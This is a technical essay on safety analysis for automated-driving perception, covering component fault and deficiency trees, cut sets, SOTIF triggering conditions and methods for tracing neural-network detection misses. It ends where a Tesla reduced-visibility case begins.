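The operator could have interrupted this sequence of events, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash. ISO would call this indirect misuse, since it made the car's behaviour harder to control but did not cause that behaviour. The NTSB also blamed Uber, which rarely checked on its operators and had removed the second operator from its test cars. Volvo's emergency braking might have provided another chance to avoid the crash, but it was inactive while Uber's system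 was driving.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The revised system takes an object's earlier positions into account and can brake to soften a collision. If Uber is right, the collision could have been avoided in the same circumstances, and the original design's insufficiencies were part of the cause. However, the claim is Uber's own and concerns a crash whose details the company already knew.

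### Components without a safety rating

Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazard with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. If the combination of severity, exposure and controllability is too low for any of these levels, they rate it QM (quality management), and normal quality processes suffice.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm base their warning about QM-rated AI components on the example of a car that mistakes a nearby road for a motorway and offers hands-off driving there. They rate the severity and controllability at 2 out of 3 and the exposure at 2 out of 4, a combination that ISO 26262 rates as QM.

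ISO 21448 requires a closer look at the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. Exposure does not affect this first decision, so the rarity of a situation can lower an ASIL rating to QM without removing the need for a SOTIF analysis. If the braking car's manufacturer argued that low sun and dark coats rarely coincide and that the driver is responsible for braking, the hazard could be rated QM and still need a SOTIF analysis.

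The example supports the claim that a QM rating doesn't prove a component is safe. It doesn't show how often QM-rated components are dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptable level and present only one case in detail.

They also derive sample requirements for the road-recognition component, which illustrate why errors need a description over time. The component should classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each of these computations counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications at five per second, so the first requirement allows 1,800 errors and the second allows one. If "one false classification" instead means one uninterrupted episode, the component could misclassify another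 type of road as a motorway for six minutes and still meet both requirements.

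## Component fault and deficiency trees

Zeller's component fault and deficiency tree (CFDT) models failed parts and deficiencies together, because hazards can involve both. It extends the component fault tree (CFT), which Bernhard Kaiser, Peter Liggesmeyer and Oliver Mäckel proposed in 2003.

### One small tree per component

A classic fault tree for a whole car soon becomes too large to check. With CFTs, engineers draw a small tree for each component and connect the trees in the same way as the components. Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, define the parts formally. Each component has inports, where it receives information, and outports, where it passes information on. Its tree contains:

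- output failure modes, which describe what can be wrong with the information at an outport
- input failure modes, which describe what can be wrong with the information at an inport
- basic events, which are failures that originate inside the component
- gates, such as AND and OR, that connect all of these

In their example, a car reads speed limits from road signs and advises the driver when to coast or brake. The camera's tree includes a frozen picture stream, corrupted pixels, missing pictures and irregular timing. The tree for the advice program, at the end of the chain, has three input failure modes: the speed limit arrives too late, is wrong or is missing. The engineer who draws this tree does not need to know why a limit is missing, because the connections lead back to the trees that contain the causes.

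For perception, an output failure mode has to specify how long the error lasts, because the car in the earlier calculation could miss a pedestrian in 18 pictures and still stop in time. AND and OR gates do not represent time, so the analyst has to write the duration into the event, for example "pedestrian missing from at least the first 19 pictures".

Component fault trees (CFTs) have the same expressive power as classic fault trees, but have advantages in how people work with them. Analysts can convert a CFT into a classic tree by removing its input and output failure modes. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared the two methods on two anonymised industrial systems. When a component changed, analysts using CFTs knew which small tree to revise, whereas in a classic tree they could easily add a new cause in the wrong place. When a team using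 CFTs found that a wrong input would be dangerous, it also had to ask the team upstream what could produce that input.

Höfig and colleagues offer these as observations and concede that it is hard to prove that one modelling technique is better than another. They also converted a finished CFT back into a classic fault tree, the form that approval authorities tend to expect. The result was logically identical to their hand-drawn tree but hard to follow.

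### What the extension adds

In his talk, Zeller writes the definition of a CFT as:

CFT = (IFM, OFM, B, G, SubCFT, C)

For a CFDT, he inserts two new symbols, D and M, and adapts the last two:

CFDT = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

Siemens' patent application, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree*, explains the symbols. Each one stands for a set. In the tree for the braking car's camera network, the sets could contain the following:

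| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IFM | Input failure modes | The camera delivers a frozen picture |
| OFM | Output failure modes | The object list omits a pedestrian |
| B | Basic events | A memory cell is stuck |
| D | Deficiencies | The network misses a dark coat against low sun |
| M | Measures against deficiencies or failures | A monitor looks for pictures the network cannot handle |
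| G | Gates | An OR gate |
| SubCFDT | Smaller trees inside this one | A tree for the chip that runs the network |
| C′ | Directed edges | The line from the stuck cell to the OR gate |

Each member of SubCFDT consists of input failure modes, output failure modes and a reference to another CFDT. The tree for the whole car can therefore contain the tree for the network, which can contain the tree for the chip.

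The edges follow a rule:

C′ ⊆ (IFM ∪ B ∪ D ∪ M ∪ G.OUT ∪ SubCFDT.OUT) × (OFM ∪ G.IN ∪ SubCFDT.IN)

The first bracket lists where an edge may start and the second where it may end. An edge may run from a deficiency to a gate, but no edge may end at a deficiency or a measure. The analyst therefore cannot show the coat and the sun as separate causes underneath the deficiency and has to mention them in the deficiency's name.

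A deficiency behaves exactly like a basic event in the logic of the tree. In 2021, before the extension, Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck used ordinary CFTs in *PANORover* and noted that these can represent both failures and functional insufficiencies. The new symbols do not allow the tree to express any new combination of causes, but they let a program sort by them, for instance to find every deficiency without a measure or every cut set in which no part has failed.

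### Does the mitigation event mean success or failure?

The patent application illustrates the method with the tree of a single component. Two events, "internal HW failure" (*F*) and "deficiencies of ML algorithm" (*D*), enter an OR gate. Its output enters an AND gate together with a third event, "runtime robustness detection" (*M*):

output failure mode = (*F* OR *D*) AND *M*

The name of the third event suggests a measure that is in place and working. But an AND gate passes a failure on only if all its inputs are active, as Reiter and colleagues point out. Suppose the coat and the sun have just defeated the network, so *D* is true. The two possible readings of *M* then give opposite results:

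| Reading of *M* | The detection works | The detection does not work |
|---|---|---|
| "The detection works" | The error gets through | The tree shows no error |
| "The detection does not work" | The tree shows no error | The error gets through |

On the first reading, the error would get through only when the safety measure works, so *M* must stand for the measure's failure. The application's plan for quantification fits this interpretation. It assigns each measure a "diagnostic coverage", roughly the share of problems the measure catches, and only the remaining share should pass through the AND gate.

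An analyst could also define *M* as "the detection works" and place a NOT gate after it. The result would be the same, but the usual search for minimal cut sets assumes that an additional event never makes the system safer, and a NOT gate breaks this assumption. Naming the event "the robustness detection misses the problem" is simpler.

The example has another weakness, because its single measure has to deal with hardware failures as well as deficiencies. A monitor that looks for unusual pictures would hardly notice a stuck memory cell, and a failed chip might disable the monitor too. The application allows a measure against failures, deficiencies or both, whereas the main claim of the granted patent describes one that mitigates both. Separate measures are easier to defend:

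output failure mode = (*F* AND *M*₁) OR (*D* AND *M*₂)

*M*₁ could mean that the computer's self-test overlooks the stuck cell, and *M*₂ that the picture monitor overlooks the glare.

Siemens also counts changes to the training data as measures, but these don't fit the AND gate well. If training on more pictures of dark coats fixes the weakness, the analyst can delete the deficiency from the tree. If it doesn't, the deficiency is unchanged, and an extra event called "retraining did not help" would add no information.

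### Cut sets for a collision and an unintended stop

Suppose the braking car is moving through a car park slowly enough to stop within the range of an ultrasonic sensor, which is a few metres. The sensor emits pulses of sound and detects their echoes. A fusion program combines the sensor's results with those of the camera network and brakes the car if either detects an obstacle. A monitor also checks the camera images and brakes the car if it finds one that the network may be unable to handle.

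The first hazard is a collision with a pedestrian in the car's path. Seven events can contribute to it:

| Component | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | *A*: they do not respond | Failure |
| Fusion | *X*: the program crashes and sends no command | Failure |
| Camera network | *H*: its computer fails, along with the monitor | Failure |
| Camera network | *D*₁: it misses a dark coat against low sun | Deficiency |
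| Camera network | *M*: the monitor does not flag the picture | Ineffective measure |
| Ultrasonic sensor | *S*: it sends out no pulses | Failure |
| Ultrasonic sensor | *D*₂: it gets no usable echo from a thick coat | Deficiency |

The trees of the four components, from the sensors to the brakes, are:

- network misses the pedestrian = *H* OR (*D*₁ AND *M*)
- ultrasonic sensor misses the pedestrian = *S* OR *D*₂
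- no braking command = *X* OR (network misses AND ultrasonic sensor misses)
- collision = *A* OR no braking command

Inserting each line into the next gives:

collision = *A* OR *X* OR [(*H* OR (*D*₁ AND *M*)) AND (*S* OR *D*₂)]

The square bracket multiplies out into four combinations, so there are six minimal cut sets: {*A*}, {*X*}, {*H*, *S*}, {*H*, *D*₂}, {*D*₁, *M*, *S*} and {*D*₁, *M*, *D*₂}. Engineers would find the first three if they looked only for broken parts, and the last if they looked only for insufficiencies. The other two combine a failure in one sensor with a deficiency in the other, so they appear only if the same tree includes both kinds of event.

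The second hazard is an unintended stop on an empty path. Its events are:

- *Z*: the brakes engage by themselves (failure).
- *Y*: the fusion program sends a command by mistake (failure).
- *N*: the monitor flags a harmless picture (deficiency).
- *E*₁: the network takes a shadow for a pedestrian (deficiency).
- *E*₂: the ultrasonic sensor takes a kerb for an obstacle (deficiency).

Each of these is enough on its own. If the developers change the fusion rule so that the network and the ultrasonic sensor have to agree, while an alarm from the monitor still brakes the car, the cut sets change as follows:

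| The car brakes if | Collision | Unintended stop |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports an obstacle | {*A*}, {*X*}, {*H*, *S*}, {*H*, *D*₂}, {*D*₁, *M*, *S*}, {*D*₁, *M*, *D*₂} | {*Z*}, {*Y*}, {*N*}, {*E*₁}, {*E*₂} |
| both sensors report an obstacle | {*A*}, {*X*}, {*H*}, {*S*}, {*D*₂}, {*D*₁, *M*} | {*Z*}, {*Y*}, {*N*}, {*E*₁, *E*₂} |

With the stricter rule, a shadow no longer stops the car, but a thick coat alone is enough to cause a collision. The tree for one hazard would show only one of these effects. Even together, the two trees represent *M* and *N* as unrelated events, although they are opposite errors of the same monitor and a more sensitive setting makes *M* rarer and *N* more frequent.

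Analysts can also use cut sets to check the tree. Reiter and colleagues turn each cut set into a simulation test by injecting its events into a model of the system and comparing the result with an error-free run. If the car still brakes when *H* and *S* are both present, the tree is wrong. For *D*₁, a tester could delete the pedestrian from the network's output, much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima deleted a vehicle. This would test how a missed pedestrian affects braking, but not whether a dark coat and low sun cause the miss.

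### The deficiency-and-effect table

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts of a system one by one and ask what would happen if each of them failed. The patent application proposes a similar table for deficiencies, the Deficiency and Effect Analysis. It shows whether the developers have defined a measure for each deficiency that could otherwise lead to a hazard. For the car in the car park, with the looser fusion rule, it could look like this:

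| Component | Deficiency | Possible hazard | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Misses a dark coat against low sun | Collision | Picture monitor |
| Camera network | Takes a shadow for a pedestrian | Unintended stop | None |
| Camera network's monitor | Flags a harmless picture | Unintended stop | None |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Gets no usable echo from a thick coat | Collision | None |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Takes a kerb for an obstacle | Unintended stop | None |

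The last column shows the gaps, but they are not equally urgent. A shadow alone stops the car, while the thick coat does harm only if the network also misses the pedestrian. The analyst needs the cut sets to see that difference. A filled cell can also mislead, because it looks the same whether the monitor catches one miss in ten or nine. Siemens therefore plans a second table that includes the diagnostic coverage of each measure, which requires numbers.

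The ultrasonic sensor already appears in the fusion tree, behind an AND gate. Because the application includes additional components among the possible measures, an analyst could also treat the sensor as a measure against the network's misses and enter "the ultrasonic sensor does not help" as an event in the network's tree. This would count the same protection twice and make the car look safer than it is.

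### Common-cause deficiencies

The cut set {*D*₁, *M*, *D*₂} requires three events at once, but a single pedestrian on a winter afternoon could bring about all three. The sun is low in winter, and people who wear dark coats then often wear thick ones. The glare that defeats the network may also defeat the monitor, which works from the same picture. Siemens uses the term "common-cause deficiency" by analogy with common-cause failures, such as two computers stopping because they share a power supply.

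CFTs handle the shared power supply well. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives an example with two processors of the same type. The analyst draws one tree for this type of processor, uses it twice, and connects both copies to a single tree for the power supply. In a classic fault tree, the power supply would have to appear in two places.

Using a tree twice is risky when it contains a deficiency. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second camera with a copy of the same network, similar to the second camera that Siemens suggests for misread stop signs. Two processors usually wear out at different times, so each can reasonably have its own basic event. But two copies of a network have the same weakness from the first day, and here both cameras record the same coat against the same sun. If the analyst uses the network's tree twice, a cut set requires the deficiency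 in both copies, as if these were separate events. The second camera would then seem to offer protection that it may not provide.

Höfig and colleagues warn against simple doubling without a precise analysis of common causes. If the networks are identical, it makes sense to assume a common cause until tests show that the second camera detects people the first one misses.

An analyst can make the shared cause visible by giving the car's surroundings a tree of their own. This tree has one outport for a thick, dark coat in the car's path and one for a low sun. The coat enters the trees of both sensors as an input failure mode, and an AND gate in each tree joins it to that sensor's weakness. Zeller's rule for edges permits this, because an edge may run from an input failure mode to a gate. Let *K* be the coat, *L* the low sun, and *I*₁ and *I*₂ the weaknesses of the network and the ultrasonic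 sensor. The cut set then becomes:

*D*₁ AND *M* AND *D*₂ = *I*₁ AND *I*₂ AND *K* AND *L* AND *M*

The car always has both weaknesses, so a coat, a low sun and an inattentive monitor are enough for a collision. The coat appears only once in this combination. The events inside the sensors are now insufficiencies. Zeller's deficiencies combine insufficiencies with triggering conditions, so the analyst has to separate the two.

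### The PANORover

Siemens tried the method on the PANORover, a remote-controlled toy vehicle that brakes or slows down when it detects an obstacle or a traffic sign, even if its driver commands otherwise. Zeller and colleagues described the rover in 2021 as having two control units. One drove the motors and read six infrared distance sensors, three at the front and three at the back. The other ran the camera network, the fusion program and a planner, which sent speed and turning limits back to the first unit. The rover in Zeller's 2023 talk has ultrasonic sensors instead of infrared ones.

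The engineers described the rover's architecture in Capella, a program for modelling systems, and added a view for drawing the trees. They drew one for each component, from the actuators back to the sensors. Zeller reports several benefits. System engineers and safety experts found it easier to communicate because they worked on the same model. Different experts could draw different trees and join them later, and some trees could be more detailed than others. The minimal cut sets showed where measures were missing.

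Zeller concludes that the method is feasible, and the case study supports this for a small vehicle, but it does not show that the trees were correct. The talk reports no miss rate for the network and no experiment in which a trigger from a tree made the rover hit something. By contrast, Xing and colleagues tested 20 of the conditions on their list with a real road sweeper. The talk also does not compare the joint trees with separate analyses of failures and insufficiencies, so it is unclear how many of the dangerous combinations in the joint trees would have been missed by separate analyses.

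Zeller also says that the analysis can show that all risks have been mitigated. This can apply only to the risks in the tree, which omits any deficiency that the engineers who built it did not think of. Elsewhere in the talk he is more cautious, calling it very challenging to identify the hazards of an autonomous system in an open world. Different situations can lead to different hazards with different causes. Engineers can add a top event for each hazard, but this makes the model more complex.

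### The safe.trAIn project

A more demanding application of CFDTs was planned in safe.trAIn, a German research project on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train, with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million. Zeller presented it in his 2023 talk under the heading "Using CFDTs to Assess a ML-based Obstacle Detection Function" and gave December 2024 as the project's planned end. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the project ran three months longer, until 31 March 2025, because of its complexity, the late delivery of test data and the work on a specification for describing the ODD of trains.

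*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project would use the trees. Engineers first model the train's architecture. In the "Failure & Deficiency Analysis" stage, they draw CFDTs from this model to find the causes of the hazards, and they refine the trees as the architecture becomes more detailed. The results help them decide on the safety requirements for each part of the train. Because developers will probably retrain the network throughout the train's life, they will have to repeat the analysis often. The researchers would like to automate as much of it as possible, but they doubt that it can work without safety experts. The paper does not include an example of a tree.

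The later publications contain little about the trees. Zeller and Schnitzer's 2025 description of the project's results bases the safety argument on a list of 22 safety concerns and does not mention CFDTs. Zeller's keynote *safe.trAIn* (2025) lists five pillars of the safety case. One is an analysis of redundancy in a system that combines lidars and a camera with several detectors, only some of which use AI. CFDTs would suit this analysis well, since its main question is whether one circumstance could make all the detectors fail at once, but the keynote contains no CFDTs or cut sets. In *Safe.trAIn*, a summary of the project for the standards body DIN, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) list a safety architecture, a concept for demonstrating safety, a virtual test field and two new standards, but no fault trees.

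The engineers may have drawn trees without publishing them. Meller and colleagues blurred their diagram of the component architecture for confidentiality, and a detailed CFDT would reveal the same structure. These publications show that the project intended to use CFDTs but provide no evidence of how well the method works on a train.

### Separate entries in medini analyze

Ansys medini analyze, a commercial program for safety analysis, does not merge weaknesses and triggers. According to Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)*, a help page for the program, engineers enter two kinds of item:

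- Limitations are weaknesses of the design, such as the limits of a sensor or a control algorithm. Engineers can attach them to a function, a component or one of its characteristics.
- Triggering conditions are external conditions, mostly operational or environmental, that lead to a limitation or a failure.

To find limitations, engineers can apply a list of guide words to each function, as they do when they look for failures, or use an editor for "System Weakness Analysis". They can then use both failures and limitations as causes in an FMEA or a fault tree. For the missed pedestrian, they would enter the network's trouble with dark figures in glare as a limitation, enter the coat and the sun as triggering conditions, and join all three with an AND gate.

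The cut sets are the same as those of a CFDT with a separate tree for the surroundings, but engineers who use medini have a separate entry for the coat from the start and can connect it to every sensor it affects. With a CFDT, they first have to notice that the coat appears in two deficiencies.

Ansys also defines "triggering condition" more broadly than ISO does, to include external conditions that lead to a failure, such as heat that destroys a camera chip. In a CFDT, the destroyed chip would be a basic event, and the heat could enter the camera's tree as an input failure mode. Ansys wrote the help page when only a preliminary version of ISO 21448 existed, and said it might add more concepts.

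Separate entries are particularly useful when a supplier delivers a component to a carmaker. Conrad and Schildbach treat the planner in their study as a component that a supplier develops without knowing the exact car it will go into. ISO 21448 allows this if the supplier states its assumptions about how the carmaker will use the component. The supplier also documents the triggering conditions and the insufficiencies that result from them. The carmaker can then compare the triggers with the ODD of its car. If the supplier delivered a CFDT instead, the carmaker would have to pick the triggers out of the names of the deficiencies. Höfig and colleagues consider a reused component tree a good starting point for a new analysis, but very risky if nobody considers how the component's environment has changed.

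## Tracing a neural network's failure to a weakness and a trigger

An analyst can enter a weakness and its trigger separately or merge them into one deficiency, but either way somebody has to find out what they are. For a neural network, the search usually starts from a recorded error. Suppose a test car's log contains the pictures in which the network missed the pedestrian in the dark coat. The engineers could proceed in six steps:

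1. Describe the scene: the height of the sun, the pedestrian's distance, clothing and posture, the road surface, and the network's score for the dark shape.
2. Gather similar scenes, including those in which the network detected the pedestrian.
3. Compare the miss rates of groups that differ in one or more conditions.
4. Vary one condition at a time in the same scene and run the same network again.
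5. Form a hypothesis about the weakness that would explain the pattern.
6. Test the hypothesis on scenes that played no part in forming it.

Engineers easily overlook the successful detections in step 2 because nobody reports them. If 60% of the missed pedestrians wore dark clothes, the engineers still need to know what percentage of the detected pedestrians did before they can link dark clothes to the misses.

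### Four miss rates

Suppose the engineers gather 32,500 recorded pedestrians and sort them by clothing and sun. The numbers are invented:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Dark clothing alone | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Low sun alone | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Both | 500 | 90 | 18% |

Dark clothing alone doubles the miss rate, and so does low sun alone. If the two effects simply multiplied, the rate for both together would be 0.5% × 2 × 2 = 2%, and the network would miss about 10 of the 500 pedestrians. If each added half a percentage point, the rate would be 1.5%. The network in fact misses 90 pedestrians, so most of these misses require the combination. On the additive assumption, the share due to the combination is

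18% − 1% − 1% + 0.5% = 16.5%

or about 82 of the 90 misses.

An engineer who looked at one condition at a time would get a much weaker signal. The network misses 2% of all people in dark clothing and 2.9% of all people in low sun, compared with about 0.6% of the others in each case. The engineer might see two moderate problems and look for two separate weaknesses. The overall miss rate of 0.95% does not reveal a problem.

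The size of the smallest group limits what the table can show. With 500 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of 18% runs from about 15% to 21%. If the log contained only 20 such pedestrians and the network missed 4 of them, the interval would run from about 6% to 44%. The engineers should count people rather than pictures, because ten consecutive pictures of the same person are almost the same observation.

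The network detects 410 of the 500 pedestrians, which suggests that the trigger has another part. Splitting the group by distance might show 84 misses among the 200 pedestrians more than 30 metres away and only 6 among the 300 closer ones. A better description of the trigger would then be a distant pedestrian in a dark coat against low sun.

### Changing the scene and changing the network

Recorded scenes often differ in ways that nobody has noted down. For example, most of the low-sun recordings might come from one long, straight road where pedestrians first appear far away, which makes it hard to tell whether low sun or distance triggers the failure. To separate the conditions, engineers keep the network unchanged and vary the scene. They can do this in a simulator, by editing a recorded image, or by having someone cross a test track twice, wearing a different coat each time.

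Suppose the network gives the dark shape a score of 0.31, below the detection threshold of 0.5. The score is 0.74 in an edited copy with a light coat and 0.69 in a copy with the sun higher in the sky. Either change is enough for a detection, so the dark coat and the low sun are both part of the trigger. The engineers should also replace the dark coat with another one that is just as dark. If the score then rises to 0.6, the network is reacting to traces of the editing, and the comparison with the light coat can't show whether the coat's darkness matters.

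This test says little about the weakness, since several weaknesses would respond to the same changes. Each makes a different prediction about cases the engineers have not looked at yet:

| Possible weakness | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| The network cannot separate figures from a background of similar brightness | It also misses grey coats in fog |
| The training pictures contain too few dark coats in low sun | It copes with fog, but also misses dark-clothed cyclists in low sun if they are equally rare in training |
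| The threshold is too high for this light | Many missed pedestrians score just below 0.5 |
| The camera records no difference between the coat and the glare | A person looking at the picture cannot find the pedestrian either |

To test the weakness itself, engineers keep the scenes and change the network. They train new versions with different additions to the training data and run all of them on the same test pictures. Invented results might look like this:

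| Extra training pictures | Missed: dark coat, low sun | Missed: grey coat, fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 15% |
| 5,000 ordinary pedestrians | 17% | 15% |
| 5,000 dark coats in low sun | 4% | 6% |

The version with ordinary pedestrians serves as a control, because any further training changes the weights and might improve the network a little. The fog column is the most informative because misses in fog also fell, even though none of the added pictures showed fog. This suggests a general weakness with low contrast rather than a narrow gap in the training data. If the miss rate in fog had stayed at 15%, the narrow gap would have been the better explanation.

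Two networks trained on the same pictures can differ because training involves chance, so each row needs several training runs. The test pictures must come from different days and places than the training pictures, or the new network may only have memorised a street. Retraining that doesn't fix the failure proves little. If adding 5,000 pictures of dark coats does not help, the network may need 50,000, or it may be too small, or the camera may not have captured the pedestrian.

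The two tests complement each other. Changing the coat shows that the coat matters for this network, but not why. Retraining shows that a different network can handle the same coat and sun, but the added pictures also contain long shadows, wet roads and woolly hats, so retraining alone does not show which of these caused the failure.

### Adding a sensor limitation in simulation

A simulator normally supplies the network with clean pictures. Engineers can write a model of a sensor's limitation, insert it between the simulated street and the network, and raise its strength step by step. For glare, a simple model adds the same amount of stray light to every part of the picture. Let *P* be the brightness of the pedestrian, *B* that of the background and *G* that of the stray light. The contrast is then

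*C* = |*P* − *B*| / (*B* + *G*)

Take a background of 100, a dark coat of 40, a light coat of 250 and stray light of 400, in arbitrary units:

| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| **Dark coat** | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| **Light coat** | 1.50 | 0.30 |

If the network needs a contrast of at least 0.2, it misses only the dark coat in glare. A single weakness in handling low contrast is therefore enough to produce a joint trigger.

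The model also makes testable predictions. The dark coat's contrast drops to 0.2 when the stray light reaches 200, and the light coat's does so at 650. If the simulated network starts to miss people near those two values, the low-contrast hypothesis has passed a fairly demanding test. If it already misses the person in the light coat at 250, something other than contrast is contributing to the failure.

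Engineers test different steps in the causal chain depending on where they insert the error. They can add stray light to the image to test whether the sensor's limitation leads to a missed detection. They can also delete a pedestrian from the network's output, but this tests only what happens after a missed detection.

An injection test covers only limitations that somebody has modelled. Real glare also produces streaks and coloured spots, which might affect a network more than the loss of contrast does. A network can also miss simulated people because they look artificial. It therefore makes sense to recreate some recorded scenes first, both hits and misses, and check that the network gives the same results on the simulated versions.

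### Searching by image attributes

The steps so far start from one miss. Engineers can also search a whole test set for groups of pictures with unusually high miss rates. They label every pedestrian with attributes such as clothing, posture, distance and height of the sun, calculate the miss rate for each combination, and examine the worst ones. Some attributes are easy to obtain, such as the position of the sun, which engineers can calculate from the time and place of the recording. Others require people or another neural network to label every picture.

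Testing so many combinations produces false alarms. With 20 attributes of three values each, there are 1,710 combinations of two values. If the engineers test all of them at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about 86 false alarms even if no attribute has any effect. To guard against this, they can simply search one half of the data and confirm the findings on the other half.

Wrong labels hide real effects. Suppose that 30% of the pedestrians labelled "dark coat, low sun" in fact belong to groups with a miss rate of 1%. The measured rate for the label is then

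0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 1% = 12.9%

This is still conspicuous, but a weaker effect could disappear.

The search cannot find a trigger that no attribute describes. One way round this is to group the missed pedestrians by the numbers the network computes internally, which tend to be similar for similar pictures. A person then looks at each group and tries to name what its pictures have in common. This grouping doesn't need a list of attributes, but a trigger can be named only if the person recognises what the pictures share.

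### Triggers found in lidar data

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues combined a search of recorded data with expert judgement. Their test car had four lidars on the corners of its roof and a neural network that detected other vehicles up to 140 metres ahead and behind. Most of the recordings came from European motorways. They counted a vehicle as missed if it was in the reference data but no detection matched its position.

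Two experts drew a Bayesian network of the possible causes of a miss. In it, a miss depends on whether other objects hide the vehicle (occlusion), whether the edge of the sensors' view cuts it off (truncation), and whether there are reflections. Weather affects reflections through the state of the road and the light. The researchers estimated the probabilities by counting cases in a random 80% of the data, then searched the other 20% for scenes that the Bayesian network explained badly.

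A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose misses depend only on occlusion and the training data contain 100,000 vehicles:

| Training case | Vehicles | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| In full view, missed | 1,800 | 0.02 |
| Largely hidden, missed | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| Largely hidden, detected | 6,000 | 0.60 |
| In full view, detected | 88,200 | 0.98 |

For each vehicle in the test data, the method calculates how many training cases were less probable than this one (*L*) and how many were equally probable (*E*). With *M* training cases in total, these give a range of p-values:

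from *L* / (*M* + 1) to (*L* + *E* + 1) / (*M* + 1)

A missed vehicle in full view has a range of 0 to 0.018, entirely below the chosen level of 0.05, so it counts as 1 surprise. A missed vehicle that is largely hidden has a range of 0.018 to 0.058, about 80% of which lies below 0.05, so it counts as 0.8. Detected vehicles count as 0. The method flags a scene if its surprises add up to more than 5% of its vehicles. In a scene with 40 vehicles, the limit is 2, so three missed vehicles in full view are enough to flag it. In a scene with ten vehicles, the limit is 0.5, so one such miss is enough, even if it happened by chance.

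Adee and colleagues flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average. They repeated the random split several times and gave the experts the scenes from the split with the most flags. For missed vehicles, there were 62 such scenes. In 33 of them, the experts could name at least one possible trigger that the diagram lacked:

| Possible trigger | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Traffic density | 20 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 20 |
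| Lane discretisation | 13 |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | 11 |
| Error in the reference data | 8 |
| Context (motorway or city) | 7 |
| Cars loaded on a trailer | 5 |
| Different height of another lane | 3 |
| Construction | 2 |
| Divider on the road | 1 |

An error in the reference data is not a triggering condition in ISO's sense, because nothing on the road caused a miss. If someone drew a reference box in the wrong place, the lidar network may have been right. The eight scenes show the need to check that a recorded miss is real before looking for its cause.

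The researchers then added some of the candidates to the diagram, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again. If a new condition helps explain the misses, fewer scenes should look surprising.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
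| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Context affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for context was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities. These counts total about 200,500, but elsewhere the paper puts the data set at around twenty thousand instances. The researchers did not test vehicle dimensions, which the experts had named as often as traffic density, and they had no labels for several other candidates, including cars on trailers.

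The number of surprising scenes fell by a quarter, which is fairly good evidence that misses are related to traffic density. It is less clear whether density causes them. Adee and colleagues concede that a missing third variable might be responsible for the effect, and that variable could be the exact degree of occlusion. If the data record occlusion only in coarse levels, a vehicle in dense traffic may be more hidden than another with the same label, and density would be a proxy for how hidden the vehicle is. Testing this would require staging the same partly hidden vehicle in light and in dense traffic.

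The researchers also did not identify what in the lidars or the network makes dense traffic difficult, and they did not retrain the network. In terms of *D* = *I* AND *T*, they found a plausible trigger, *T*, but not the insufficiency, *I*.

### One miss, several explanations

The main difficulty in tracing a miss is that different pairs of weakness and trigger can predict the same errors. Suppose every dark-coated pedestrian whom the network missed in low sun was also more than 30 metres away and walking across the road. At least three explanations then fit the log equally well:

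- The network cannot handle low contrast, and the coat and the sun trigger the miss.
- The network cannot handle small figures, and the distance and the glare trigger it.
- The network has learned to look for two separate legs, and a long coat in side view triggers it.

To tell which explanation is right, the engineers need scenes for which the explanations predict different results, such as a dark coat at 15 metres or a short jacket at 40. More recordings of the same kind will not help. The engineers can stage the scenes they need only after someone has thought of the rival explanations, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

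Two explanations of a miss can both be correct. If a camera with more dynamic range would have prevented the miss, and so would a better-trained network, then the camera and the network each have an insufficiency with respect to the same trigger. Engineers can then ask which change would prevent the most misses without causing new ones, since asking which insufficiency is the true cause has no useful answer.

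Other errors follow no attribute that a person would name. In 29 of the 62 scenes with surprising misses, the experts in the lidar study identified no new trigger. Adee and colleagues call these scenes acceptable random occurrences, but add that a trigger may still be present. Adee's doctoral thesis on the same framework, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), distinguishes randomness from a lack of knowledge, and both from complete ignorance, which one can never rule out for a car on public roads. An unexplained miss looks the same in all three cases, so "acceptable" is too generous a word. Whether a miss is acceptable depends on how often such misses occur and what they lead to, not on whether an expert can explain them.

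### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a case that closely resembles the pedestrian in low sun. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor.

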